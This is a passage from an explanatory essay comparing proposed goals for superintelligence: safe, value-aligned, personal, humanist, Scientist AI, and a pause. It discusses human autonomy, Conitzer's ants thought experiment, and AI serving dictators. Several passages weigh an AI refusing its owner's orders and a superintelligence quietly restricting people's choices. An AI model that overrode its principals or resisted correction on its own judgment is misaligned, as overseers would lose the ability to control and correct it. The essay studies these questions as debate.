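The phrase "value-aligned superintelligence" seems uncommon, and "aligned" or "safe" superintelligence seems more usual. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "superalignment", "safe ASI" and "value-aligned next-generation AI". It divides alignment into task competence (whether the system does what it is told) and value conformity (whether it does what it ought to). The goal in *Super Co-alignment* is AGI and ASI that are "aligned with ethical values, safe, controllable, and pro-social". The plant owner's order shows that these qualities can conflict, because a system he fully controlled would not be pro-social.

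Companies have chosen other adjectives, such as "safe". Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and the company's only intended product is safe superintelligence. It said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. "Safe" is a less controversial goal than "value-aligned" because people with very different values can agree that a machine should not cause a catastrophe. But a safe superintelligence might do little good, or do good only for its owners. Calling it safe also doesn't specify who may use it or for what.

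Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. Each person would have an AI that helped them pursue their own goals, which he contrasted with a central system that automated all valuable work. His approach could spread power widely and avoid choosing one set of values for everyone, but it does little to protect third parties. The plant owner and the people in the town would each have a superintelligence, and the result might depend on who could afford more computing power. Meta could also keep considerable influence over systems that ran on its computers.

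Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, used the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 for advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. He emphasised systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A medical system with no access to weapons or financial markets would be less dangerous than one that could do everything. But a system that excelled only at medicine would not meet Bostrom's or DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. A promise to serve humanity also doesn't specify what the system should do when people want incompatible things.

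In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of machine called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain what it observed and answer questions with appropriate uncertainty, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's plan was likely to cause harm. Leaving decisions to people avoids some of the difficulty of giving an agent good values, but people could still make bad decisions. If the plant owner asked where inspectors were least likely to look for waste, an accurate answer would help him poison the town.

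People might soon turn a machine that only answers questions into an agent. Herd points out that anyone with access to it could give it tools and repeatedly tell it to keep pursuing a goal. He expects people to do this almost immediately, because an agent can get more done.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. These conditions apply to the decision to build superintelligence as well as to the machine itself. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the statement.

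The statement requires public consent, which none of the companies' adjectives do, but it doesn't specify how to measure that consent or whether people in one country could give it for everyone else. It also leaves open whose values the machine should have. Its requirement that superintelligence be controllable might even exclude a value-aligned one, depending on whether a system that refuses to poison a town counts as under control.

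### Human autonomy

Even a superintelligence with excellent values might leave people with too little control over their own lives. In an essay for the University of Cambridge, the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold accept that powerful AI needs to be "human-friendly", but note that humans are not reliably human-friendly themselves. People easily ignore the suffering of strangers, for example. Price and Vold therefore want machines that are superhuman in their ethics as well as their intelligence, but recognise that such machines might restrict what people can do.

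Price and Vold use the example of an AI that allocates resources in a health system. It might treat patients more fairly and save taxpayers money, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. A superintelligence could restrict people's choices in most of life, perhaps so skilfully that they didn't notice. Price and Vold ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". They acknowledge that losing a freedom can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to own slaves.

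An obvious reply is that people value autonomy, so a value-aligned system would protect it. It could prevent murder but leave people free to choose bad careers or waste their money. A system that managed every detail of people's lives would not be aligned with what they care about.

This answers much of the worry about constant interference, but people would still depend on the system's continued restraint. *On Controllability of AI* compares people in this position to babies, whose parents may share their interests and keep them very safe, although the babies are not in control. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may find this acceptable, but anyone who thinks people should govern themselves, even badly, will consider it a real loss.

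### Values that don't fit a superintelligence's options

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, raises a different difficulty. A superintelligence would have options that people have never imagined, and human concepts might give little guidance about them. Since no human can give examples of such options, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and he tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants.

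In one memoir, the humans do only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. These humans never develop science, so they can't help when disease destroys the colonies. In another, the humans have more freedom but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed huge numbers of anteaters and release them near the ants. The ants couldn't have ruled this out in advance, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

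Stricter rules make the humans safer for the ants but less useful to them. If the humans may only give information, as in Scientist AI, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain an infectious disease. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In another version, the humans must never change the anthill, and they protect it by settling other planets, though the ants might have liked to go too.

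The last memoir resembles CEV. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some ants should travel close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The council might end up imposing its own view of what is good for ants.

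The argument depends on how large the gap is. A machine could meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence without having ideas that no human could understand. If people could follow its explanations with enough time and help, they could still make informed choices. Conitzer considers this possibility but suspects that something important does lie beyond human understanding. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Yet they can use the theory to make accurate predictions, so people may be able to make sensible decisions about something they only partly understand.

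Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would be easier to trust if moral realism is true, but he too warns that the morally right outcome might not be good for humans. He suggests that aligning a vastly superior intelligence really well might require solving all of philosophy, but that people might still find a reasonably good solution if they avoided a race and took time to reflect.

### Rejecting a handover

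In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams reports that he expects superintelligence soon and wants it to give all humans "greater agency and empowerment". He believes this is possible, but probably only if the whole industry changes course.

The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked governments to intervene. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates an international agreement with China. The pause would give society time to adapt and to decide democratically how to proceed.

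Wang's principle also needs more detail. Few people would object if an AI managed traffic lights, but many would object if it chose the government. People might hand over thousands of decisions between these extremes, one at a time, because the AI made them better, as the hospital did with its prescriptions. To prevent a handover, a society would have to decide which powers people must keep even if a machine would use them better.

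### Rule by whoever controls it

Instruction-following AGI would keep humans in charge, but not necessarily all of them. Herd regards this as its greatest drawback and thinks the most likely outcome is that developers succeed at technical alignment but society fails to manage the result. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* warns that solving intent alignment before AI is aligned with society's values could make a catastrophe more likely.

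Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. An obedient superintelligence with enough robots could do their jobs, which would remove this limit on a dictator's power. The danger begins well before superintelligence. Common Dreams points out that governments and companies can already use AI to conduct mass surveillance and manipulate opinion. It quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and thinks the real risk is the people who control the technology.

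Herd offers some grounds for hope. Leaders who took the danger seriously could ask their AI for advice and might become wiser. They might also limit how many AGIs exist, as the United States and Russia cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But a leader can ignore good advice, and limiting the number of AGIs leaves more power with the few people who have one. If many people had their own AGI, no single ruler would control them all, but Herd fears that the advantage would go to whoever attacked first.

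A value-aligned superintelligence could refuse to serve a dictator, but the same independence would make it dangerous if its values were wrong. A possible compromise is a system that can refuse orders but never resists shutdown. It could refuse to pump waste into the mine and still let the plant owner turn it off, which would do the town no harm. If its refusal were a mistake, people could correct it. However, the owner might retrain it to be less scrupulous and give the order again. The town would therefore also need laws about who may change the system's values, and independent inspectors with the power to enforce them.
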